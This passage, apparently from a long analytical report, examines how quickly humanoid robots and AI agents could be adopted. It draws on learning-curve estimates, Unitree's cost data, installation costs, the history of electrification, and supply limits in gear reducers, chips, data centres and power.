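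Forecasts from market researchers and consultants differ more than those from the banks. The research firm IDTechEx expects the average price of a humanoid robot to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to about $37,000 in 2030, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. It forecasts a market of about $25 billion in the early 2030s and shipments of almost 1.8 million robots in 2036. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) forecasts a market of $300 billion by 2035 in its baseline scenario and $750 billion in a more optimistic one. Roland Berger says its forecast relies partly on analogies with how supply chains grew in other industries, so it is the clearest example of a forecast that implies the small-unit pattern without naming it.

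IDTechEx is also the most cautious about how much low prices can increase adoption. It considers falling hardware costs necessary but not sufficient, because the robot has to do valuable work reliably. It estimates that a humanoid bought in 2026 pays for itself in about six months if it is busy most of the time, and in about 15 months at medium use.

These forecasts were all written for investors and companies that want to enter the market. They show what the industry expects, but they are weak evidence that it will happen.

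### What humanoid prices show so far

Nobody has a reliable learning rate for humanoids yet. The best public data come from one company, Unitree, and the rate calculated from them varies widely depending on how one counts. Unitree's listing prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), contains sales and average prices. *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026) reports the gross margin, which is the share of the price left after production costs. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

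| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |
| Production cost per robot (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,000 | 61,300 |

Unitree's cumulative sales rose from 5 to 5,632, which is ten doublings, the same number as in Todd's estimate. Production cost fell by only 16% over that span, whereas Todd's rate of 20% per doubling would have cut it by 89%.

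| Doublings counted | Price cut per doubling | Production cost cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree's own sales, 2023 to 2025 (10.1) | 12% | 2% |
| Unitree's own sales, 2024 to 2025 (3.8) | 11% | 7% |
| Whole industry's output, 2023 to 2025 (about 4) | 27% | 4% |

The last row assumes that industry output doubled every six months throughout. Unitree's learning rate is better than solar's if calculated from its price cuts and the industry's doublings, but almost zero if calculated from its production costs and its own sales. Production cost is the better guide, but the 2023 figure comes from five robots, so the 7% from 2024 onwards is probably the least bad of the six estimates.

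Much of the fall in price also came from a change in what Unitree sells. In 2023 it sold only the full-size H1. The mid-size G1, which is cheaper to make, went on sale in 2024, and the average price fell by 333,000 yuan that year, 78% of the whole decline between 2023 and 2025. Unitree says it cut prices in 2025 because of growing competition, but those cuts account for at most about a fifth of the total decline. The move to smaller models has continued. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* gives a starting price of 85,000 yuan for the G1, almost three times that of the newer R1. A smaller robot may open a new market, but it isn't a cheaper version of the machine in Todd's calculation, which has to do an adult's physical work.

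Prices reported elsewhere don't settle the matter. Robotics and Automation News (2026) puts most commercial humanoids between $20,000 and $120,000, and advanced industrial models above $250,000. It estimates that costs have fallen 40% to 60% in the past few years, but it bases that estimate on prices too.

There is some evidence of faster learning in Unitree's older business, four-legged robots. Their production cost per robot, calculated the same way, fell from about 21,500 yuan in 2023 to 13,100 in 2025, while annual sales grew from 3,121 to 23,037. Counting only sales since 2023, the cost fell about 14% with each doubling of cumulative sales. Including earlier sales would raise that rate because there would be fewer doublings, but some of the fall came from the growing share of the cheaper Go2 model rather than from learning. Learning could also speed up for humanoids. Unitree still assembles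 its robots mostly by hand, and its machinery was worth only 11 million yuan at the end of 2025, compared with annual revenue of 1.7 billion, so most of the savings from automated production are still to come.

### Choosing a learning model

Even with a well-measured learning rate, a forecast depends on which earlier production counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) show this in *The structure of technological learning* with electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main types are alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers. If both share one learning curve, PEM starts from about 24 gigawatts of past installations, nearly all of them alkaline, whereas on its own curve it starts from about 1 gigawatt, so its early doublings come much sooner. With the same 20% learning rate, halving the cost of the PEM stack, the core of the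 machine, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes about $60 billion of investment on the shared curve and about $3 billion on the separate one.

Humanoids raise the same question. Todd's $10,700 estimate assumes they are a new product, with about 20,000 built so far. If they instead share a cost curve with the 5 million industrial robots already in use, building 20 million humanoids is only 2.3 doublings, and the same 20% rate gives a cost of about $60,000. The actual cost is probably between the two. Makers of cars, drones and factory robots have bought motors, sensors and batteries in bulk for years, so much of the price fall in these parts has already happened, but that isn't true of humanoid hands.

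Atouife and Jenkins also assume a 20% learning rate for the stacks but only 10% for supporting equipment, engineering and construction, which make up most of the cost. These savings may also stay local, because permits, wages and contractors differ between countries. Assuming local rather than global learning changes the forecast US cost in 2030 by about $215 per kilowatt.

Separating hardware from installation in the same way changes Todd's result. Suppose a $100,000 humanoid needs another $100,000 of integration, safety work and training before it is useful, in line with the trade's rule of thumb for factory arms. If both costs have a 20% learning rate, the $200,000 total falls to about $21,000 after ten doublings. If installation has a 10% learning rate instead, the total is about $46,000, three quarters of it for installation. If installers also learn only from work in their own country,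 and their experience doubles five times while world output doubles ten times, the total is about $70,000.

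## The case that installation and reorganisation set the pace

The installed cost of a factory robot includes the robot itself, a gripper, safety equipment, programming, staff training and the production lost while everyone adjusts. If the robot is a small part of that cost, a cheaper robot does little to speed adoption, and the pace depends on how quickly users can change the work around the machine. Economists have described this pattern in the adoption of the electric motor. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have applied it to AI, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a related argument about robots.

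### What the first robot costs

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and each site needs $90,000 of integration and safety work, however many robots it has. If P is the price of a robot, S the cost of preparing the site and n the number of robots there, the installed cost of each robot is

P + S/n

| Robots at the site | Installed cost per robot | If the robot's price halves | If the site work halves |
|---|---|---|---|
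| 1 | $120,000 | $105,000 (12.5% less) | $75,000 (37.5% less) |
| 10 | $39,000 | $24,000 (38% less) | $34,500 (12% less) |
| 100 | $30,900 | $15,900 (49% less) | $30,450 (1% less) |

Halving the robot's price cuts the cost of a first installation by only 12.5%, a third of the saving from halving the cost of the site work. The two savings are equal when three robots are installed, and with more than three the robot's price matters more. A manufacturer with hundreds of identical workstations should therefore respond strongly to falling prices, while a workshop that needs one robot should hardly respond.

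The $90,000 is on the high side. The trade's rule of thumb is that a complete cell around a $30,000 arm costs $60,000 to $90,000, so everything except the arm costs $30,000 to $60,000. With $45,000 of site work, the middle of that range, halving the robot's price would still cut the cost of the first installation by only 20%.

Site work also weakens one of the main advantages of small units, that a firm can try one before buying more. Here the trial costs $120,000, and if it fails, the firm can resell the robot but not the programming. Suppose each robot saves $40,000 a year, about what an American manual worker earns. A single robot then pays for itself in three years, or a little over two and a half if its price halves. Ten robots pay for themselves in just under a year. Mansfield found that firms adopt more profitable innovations faster, so large sites should adopt well before small ones.

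The saving at ten robots assumes that all ten do the same job. If each needs its own gripper, program and safety assessment, the site work has to be repeated for each one, and every robot costs $120,000. Small-batch factories and repair shops are closer to this case than car plants are.

Software has installation costs too. An AI agent at $20 a month costs $240 a year. If an employee who earns $40 an hour spends 20 hours learning to use it and check its work, that time costs $800, more than three years of the subscription. Economists use the term "co-invention" for the work users do to redesign their tasks, software and organisation, and have studied it most closely in business computing.

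### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of this delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by 1881. In 1899, electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories. They reached half around 1920, and the big productivity gains came in the following decade, some 40 years after the first power stations. If the motors' share followed a logistic curve, it took about 33 years to go from 1% to 50%, compared with a little over nine years for home computers.

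Factories could add motors one at a time, but their buildings were laid out for steam power. According to a summary of David's argument on History News Network, a single huge steam engine powered an entire production line, so owners stacked the floors around it, and the drive belts all ran at the same speed. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but didn't change the layout.

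The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes this shift between 1880 and 1930, and finds that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output per unit of labour and capital. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have one storey and a lighter roof. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. American manufacturing productivity grew much faster after the First World War, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes this to the new kind of factory.

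Many firms reorganised only when they put up a new building, because a steam-powered mill that still made money was worth keeping. David also pointed to the price of electricity, which fell in real terms once regional utilities replaced factories' own generators. Reorganisation was therefore one of several causes of the delay.

Other general-purpose technologies were also slow to raise productivity, though not always for the same reason. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam raised British productivity only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries at first made up a small share of the economy. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good precedent for AI but wants to give equal weight to other episodes, such as the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies.

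### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the stages with software. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, people making simple apps for themselves are the early adopters, and extreme personalisation of software is the eventual adaptation.

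Better models mainly speed up the first two stages. Adaptation often needs many people to agree, and they may not agree even when doing so would bring benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the costs of failing to modernise are enormous and obvious.

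In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to people who cite ChatGPT's fast growth as proof of rapid diffusion. They distinguish deployment, when a product becomes available, from diffusion, when people make real use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But some barriers can fall quickly. Users had to pick these models from a menu until GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI could make that change for everyone at once, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

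Bottlenecks in the work itself are harder to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier technology has already made efficient, while regulation or other outside constraints slow the rest. If a step takes 20% of a process's time and AI does it ten times faster, the whole process takes only 18% less time. Even a free AI that did the step instantly would save no more than 20% unless someone changed the other steps.

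The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that AI might soon improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the limits on AI's impact lie mostly outside the AI, so a better design would not remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still defend the original essay's main claim, that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. But the research organisation they announced there will also study the prospects of self-improvement, which the original essay barely mentioned.

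The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's impacts may be gradual at first but denies that AI must therefore follow the path of earlier technologies. The logistic curve supports this objection because its early stretch is always slow, so both sides should expect slow early effects. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson cited average economic growth and American unemployment below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, but this evidence is limited for the same reason.

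Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. That makes it hard to refute, but forecasters can't get a growth rate from it, because their framework is consistent with organisational change taking five years or 40.

### Brooks on hands, falls and scale

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, and Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. Brooks therefore has unusual experience of selling robots in volume, and also a commercial interest in people doubting humanoid robots.

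Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), points out that the case for humanoids rests on avoiding reorganisation, since the robot is supposed to take over an existing job as it is already done. For that, it needs hands about as good as a person's. The dominant robot hand is still the two-fingered parallel gripper, developed in the mid-1960s, and nobody has made a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for industry. Meanwhile, shippers have changed the work to suit the robots by moving to soft packages that suction cups can easily pick up.

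Figure and Tesla, two American humanoid makers, planned to teach their robots dexterity mainly with video of people at work. Brooks thinks this will fail because video doesn't record force or touch. Speech recognition and image labelling systems also learned from huge datasets, but engineers first built in ways of processing sound and images, and robotics has no equivalent for touch. The argument's weak point is that language models became fluent without any experience of the world, which Brooks acknowledges surprised almost everyone. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) still expects the dexterity of robots in use to be "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he says it may improve markedly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists in March 2025 that useful humanoids were only a few years away, according to Scientific American.

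Walking is the other obstacle. Today's humanoids use powerful motors to balance, and their legs can swing with great force when they fall. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so it releases about 16 times as much energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. The standard emergency stop cuts power to the motors, which would make a balancing robot fall over.

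Many makers reduce the danger by building smaller robots, but a light humanoid can't carry much or support an elderly person. The cheapest models may therefore be safe enough to need little site work but too weak for most of the jobs in the forecasts. Full-size models would need fences or separate areas, which bring back the installation costs that the human shape was meant to avoid.

Brooks also doubts that robot prices will fall as far as forecasters expect. He reasons that machines that move real loads are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd expects a ninefold fall from the first thousandfold increase in output alone. In the example above, a fourfold fall would cut the robot's price to $7,500 and the cost of the first installation to $97,500, only 19% less than before.

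The last part of the case is historical. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, that hardware takes longer, and that reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of deployment at scale. The main hardware example is the driverless car. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about one driving on a German motorway, and in 2026 Waymo, the American leader, had a licence for only about 4,000 cars in San Francisco.

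These are examples rather than a representative sample, and the driverless-car example starts with a research demonstration instead of a finished product. When a reader suggested that adoption is speeding up, Brooks replied that it is a mistake to think this time is different. But in the national records that Greene and colleagues analysed, technologies launched later did spread faster. They estimate that a technology launched 40 years after a typical one would have a diffusion time of 19 years instead of 29. This is faster than Brooks's account implies, but far slower than forecasts of a billion robots a year within a decade imply.

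### Robots that need little installation

The best reply to this case is that the site work exists because today's robots are limited. Factories pay for programming because the robot can't follow instructions, for fixtures because it can't cope with a part in the wrong place, and for fences because it can't safely work near people. A general-purpose robot would need little of this work if it could learn from a spoken instruction or a demonstration and use the same doors, stairs and tools as people. If site work fell from $90,000 to $5,000, the first robot would cost $35,000 installed, and halving the robot's price would cut the installed cost by 43%. The small-unit pattern would then apply even to a workshop that needs a single robot.

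Such a robot would also move the cost of integration from the user to the maker. Today integrators solve many of the same problems again at each site. If a maker spent $1 billion teaching its robots a set of skills and sold a million of them, the teaching would cost $1,000 per robot, and a software update could add the skills to robots already in use.

The electric motor may be a poor guide to humanoid robots. A motor replaced a source of power, and most of the gain came from rearranging the factory. A humanoid would replace a worker at an existing workstation, so the owner would start saving on wages straight away. Rearranging the factory could bring further gains, but the first purchase would not depend on them.

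AI agents might also do some of the reorganising. They could write the software that connects a robot to a warehouse's stock system, test layouts in simulation or redesign an office process around another agent. If half of the $90,000 is engineering and programming, and agents cut that half by 90%, the first robot would cost $79,500 installed, 34% less, with no change in the robot's own price. Agents would have less effect on fencing, safety approval and negotiations with staff. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models.

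New firms can avoid reorganisation by designing their work around robots and agents from the start. The speed of adoption would then depend on how fast these firms grew and how fast older firms copied them or closed.

Some robots already need almost no installation. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), says iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Robust.AI's warehouse robots work without remote operators, and any worker can redirect one by taking hold of it. Both products avoid site work by doing one narrow job. A general-purpose robot would have to avoid site work across thousands of jobs, and Brooks says nobody has yet demonstrated a robot that can navigate an ordinary cluttered home. Robotaxis are the closest test so far of fitting a machine into a space built for people. Waymo didn't need new roads, but it does need remote staff to advise its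 cars and gig workers for tasks such as closing doors that passengers leave open.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The most direct evidence would be the time and money spent between a robot's delivery and its first full shift of useful work. If the reply is right, both should fall quickly from one year's installations to the next for the same job, and a customer's staff should be able to move a robot to a new job without calling an integrator. If installation sets the pace, robot prices will fall while the other costs stay about the same.

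The size of buyers would also help show whether site work had become cheap. Its cost weighs most heavily on firms that need only one or two robots, so it would be a strong sign if small firms started buying as readily as large ones. Large orders from a few carmakers would not show this, because even expensive site work is affordable when the cost is spread over hundreds of robots. Shipments to laboratories and for marketing are even less informative, because those buyers don't need the robot to fit into a production line.

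A clear threshold for safety is whether regulators and insurers let full-size walking robots work beside people without fences. A reader who appears to speak for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, replied to Brooks's September 2025 essay that 24 months, or around September 2027, was a conservative timeline for a robot that could do this in industry. Brooks told the reader not to expect it that soon.

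For AI agents, the useful measures are how many hours of staff time each new task takes to set up and how many of the supplier's engineers each customer needs. If agents are doing the reorganising, both should fall as the models improve, and firms that bought agents but left their processes alone should gain nearly as much as firms that redesigned their work. If nearly all the gains went to the firms that redesigned, agents would be following the same pattern as the electric motor.

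## The case that small machines depend on large projects

A customer can buy one humanoid robot or one AI subscription, but the supplier needs factories, chip plants or power stations before it can serve a million customers. If these large projects take years to build, they limit how fast the small product can spread, even if it costs nothing to install.

Suppose demand for a product doubles every D months and a new plant takes L months to build. By the time the plant opens, demand has grown by a factor of

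2^(L/D)

If demand doubles every six months, a plant that takes nine months to build opens into a market 2.8 times as large as when work began, and one that takes two years opens into a market 16 times as large. If demand doubles only every eight years, the market grows just 19% during two years of construction. Long construction times therefore matter most for the products that forecasters expect to spread fastest. The owner has to bet on a market that doesn't exist yet, or build for today's market and leave later customers waiting.

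McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes a stalemate in the supply of humanoid robot parts. Suppliers won't build dedicated production lines while volumes are low, and volumes stay low while parts are expensive. The parts for one humanoid typically cost $30,000 to $150,000, and a common long-term target is under $20,000. McKinsey is a consultancy that advises suppliers and urges them to invest, so it has a commercial reason to present shortages as opportunities.

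### How fast robot output could grow

Denain and Rivière tried to estimate how long buyers would have to wait for robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In that scenario, money and demand would no longer limit how fast output could grow. They started from output in 2025 and the trend since 2022, and assumed that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers would run the expansion.

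| Robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months |

Unit size does not explain these differences. Most of the wheeled robots are robot vacuums, which are cheap, but their output takes seven times as long to double as humanoid output. Humanoids are growing quickly partly because there are so few of them. Denain and Rivière are more confident in the quadruped trend because quadrupeds already do useful work in inspection and security.

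They then looked at how much past emergencies sped up production. In the table, a growth rate of 2 means output doubled each year, and the last column is the second rate divided by the first.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
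| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for robots, which leaves out the lowest ratio, for drones, and the highest, for synthetic rubber. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency.

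For quadrupeds, output that doubles every ten months grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2- to 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

These comparisons could mislead in either direction. Robots that could do much of the world's manual work would be worth far more than tanks, so makers would have more money to solve problems. But wartime governments could order entire industries to change what they made, and robot makers have no such power.

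### Factories and reducers

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting an existing plant can be quicker than building a new one. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

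Robot factories would need a lot of space, but not an extraordinary amount. Agility's RoboFab plant covers 70,000 square feet and makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. If it reached 60% of its target, it would make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, close to a car factory's 0.1 cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

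Most parts are also plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The main exception is the precision reducer, a compact gearbox between a motor and a joint.

An electric motor spins quickly but with little turning force, while a robot's joint has to move slowly and forcefully. A reducer is a set of gears that lowers the speed and raises the force. If a motor turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute with half a newton metre of torque, a 100-to-1 reducer turns the joint at 30 revolutions a minute with up to 50 newton metres, minus losses to friction. That is enough to hold a five-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre arm. The gears also have to fit closely, because a tenth of a degree of slack at the shoulder lets a hand 70 centimetres from it move by more than a millimetre.

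Humanoids use three main types of reducer. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, and cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers, also called harmonic reducers, fit into tight spaces such as wrists. They transmit motion through a flexible gear that bends as it turns (Global Times, *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand*, 2026).

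| Reducer | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Most humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

The limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year is roughly 30 times the output of 2025. It is optimistic because it assumes that all reducers go into humanoids, though makers of factory arms need them too. The next scarcest parts are torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position. Current output of each is enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year.

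More dexterous hands would lower the limit. Denain and Rivière's figures are for a fairly simple robot with about 22 reducers. McKinsey counts 28 actuators, the units that move the joints, in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its hands. If most makers adopted hands like these, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Denain and Rivière doubt that this would delay early growth much, since warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need such hands.

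McKinsey agrees that gears are a bottleneck but disagrees about which ones. It considers cycloidal drives easier to scale because other industries already use them, and worries more about strain wave gears, which a few firms make with specialised tools and long quality checks. It is even more concerned about planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into straight-line motion. Denain and Rivière estimate that current output would be enough for 1.5 million humanoids. McKinsey also points to magnets, since China controls about 90% of magnet processing and Elon Musk has said magnet supply affected Optimus production.

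### From millions to a billion

In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, when they expect makers to be producing about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of growth at the wartime rates would raise output to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their final estimates are lower because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, and parts shortages would ease only after about a year.

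| Annual rate at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard or near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid row depends mostly on reducers. Based on existing expansion plans, reducer output seems likely to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. A surge in demand might raise output 10- to 30-fold. The existing plans would be enough to meet Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, so reducer supply is an obstacle only to much higher forecasts.

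Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year is 100 times the top of Epoch's plausible range. Some of the gap arises because Todd allows up to five years for the expansion, while Epoch's range is for three years in, at the end of 2030. If output doubled every year from 10 million at that point, it would reach a billion in mid-2037. If it doubled every six months, it would reach a billion in early 2034. But if Todd's five years also started at the end of 2027, output would have to grow tenfold in both 2031 and 2032, more than twice as fast as synthetic rubber output grew in wartime.

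The starting points do not explain the gap, because Todd starts from 10,000 robots a year and Denain and Rivière start from 200,000. Denain and Rivière's higher starting point should make their result higher.

The treatment of car factories matters more, because Todd estimates their capacity by weight and floor space gives a much lower figure. At 0.1 cars per square foot, producing 90 million cars a year takes about 900 million square feet. With the density assumed for RoboFab and Todd's 50% conversion rate, that space would produce about 40 million humanoids a year, compared with about 840 million by weight. RoboFab has not yet reached that density, although better production lines or smaller robots might exceed it.

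Converted car plants would also need parts. Building a billion humanoids a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Giving each robot a two-kilowatt-hour battery would use all the batteries the world makes today. Todd accepts that some part, such as a particular sensor, could become the bottleneck.

The two estimates also differ in how they treat a possible speedup from AI. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones. Denain and Rivière leave this out. They also leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after makers have deployed many capable machines.

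*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate on the same question between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra asks whether one could extrapolate if production of such robots doubled every year from 1,000. At that pace, it would take about 16 years to make 100 million, within Lee's range. Lee agrees that growth is fairly predictable once mass production starts, but he thinks the need for repairs could delay that start, since nobody would buy a robot whose elbow motor wore out every week.

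### Chips, buildings and power for AI agents

An AI model is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing. Forethought argues that a developer could run millions of copies of a powerful new system straight away, while making millions of perfect humanoid robots would take years. But each copy needs computing power for as long as it runs.

Chip rents give a rough idea of what it costs to run AI agents. SpaceX rents out small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for $10 to $12 per chip per hour, according to *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). Suppose ten agents can share a chip that rents for $11 an hour, though the real number varies widely with the model and the task. A $20 monthly subscription then pays for about 18 hours of one agent's work, and an agent that runs around the clock costs about $800 a month. Running 100 million agents at once would take 10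 million AI chips, about as many as JPMorgan estimates the industry shipped in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how the wait for computing power grows with the amount a developer needs.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
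| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Although one new subscriber needs no construction, adding a hundred million might require every step in the table. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. Investors are also unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once, so they wait for returns from each stage before paying for the next. Epoch calculated that if OpenAI kept growing at its past rate, it would have a trillion dollars of computing hardware by about 2030, and that longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

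There is little sign of a slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power capacity every ten months since mid-2024. However, these figures cover only the largest site, and a slowdown would appear in them late because a data centre that opens in 2026 usually broke ground at least a year earlier.

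Data centres cost about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear plant. Quartz (2026) reports that five sites of that size were due to start up in 2026, the fastest within 12 months of starting construction. Other large sites take up to 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

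Getting power to a data centre often takes longer than constructing the building. The shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most of the United States, but the average wait for power is four years (Lovely, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, 2026). Large transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive (Global Data Center Hub, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, 2026). If demand for power doubled every ten months, it would grow almost eightfold in those 128 weeks. Some companies therefore order equipment before they have a customer for the electricity. Chevron bought seven large gas turbines about two years before it agreed to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

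American power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from a grid connection request to operation, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50% to 60% of data centre projects would probably run late. Data centre projects also face local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

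Chip production has its own bottlenecks, which move as suppliers respond. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, four chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its most advanced logic chips. The packaging shortage eased in the first half of 2026, according to Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that cloud companies would spend more in 2026 if chip factories could make enough logic and memory chips.

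In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, according to the analyst Nick Patience. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These figures overstate the shortage somewhat because they include companies that had used up their plan's allowance.

Chip rents suggest the shortage may be easing. SpaceX charged $15 or more an hour for its small Blackwell clusters before the cut, and Parekh reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. JPMorgan expects AI chip shipments to grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 23.3 million in 2027. But even after a recent fall, rents for Nvidia's widely used B200 chip were 48% higher than in late August.

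### How quickly supply can respond

Drones are the best counterexample to the idea that small machines need large factories. Production of small video-guided drones for the war in Ukraine began in workshops and reached over 2 million a year. Denain and Rivière think drone output could rise sooner than humanoid output because of this. But drones also need simpler parts, such as propellers, which are much easier to make than the precision reducer gears in humanoids. Humanoid makers could assemble robots in workshops too, but they would still have to wait for those gears.

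Gear makers can expand without the cleanrooms that chip factories need, and Chinese firms are investing heavily and accepting low margins. The gear maker Apex Dynamics has already reported double-digit profit growth, led by its reducer business (Liao, 2026, *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers*). Global Times reports that China's market for harmonic reducers is on course to grow from 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 to 4.8 billion in 2026. If that 26% growth continued, the market would double in three years, in line with Epoch's lower estimate for reducer output. A tenfold increase by 2030 would take growth of about 58% a year. The market figures measure sales, so output may be growing faster if prices are falling.

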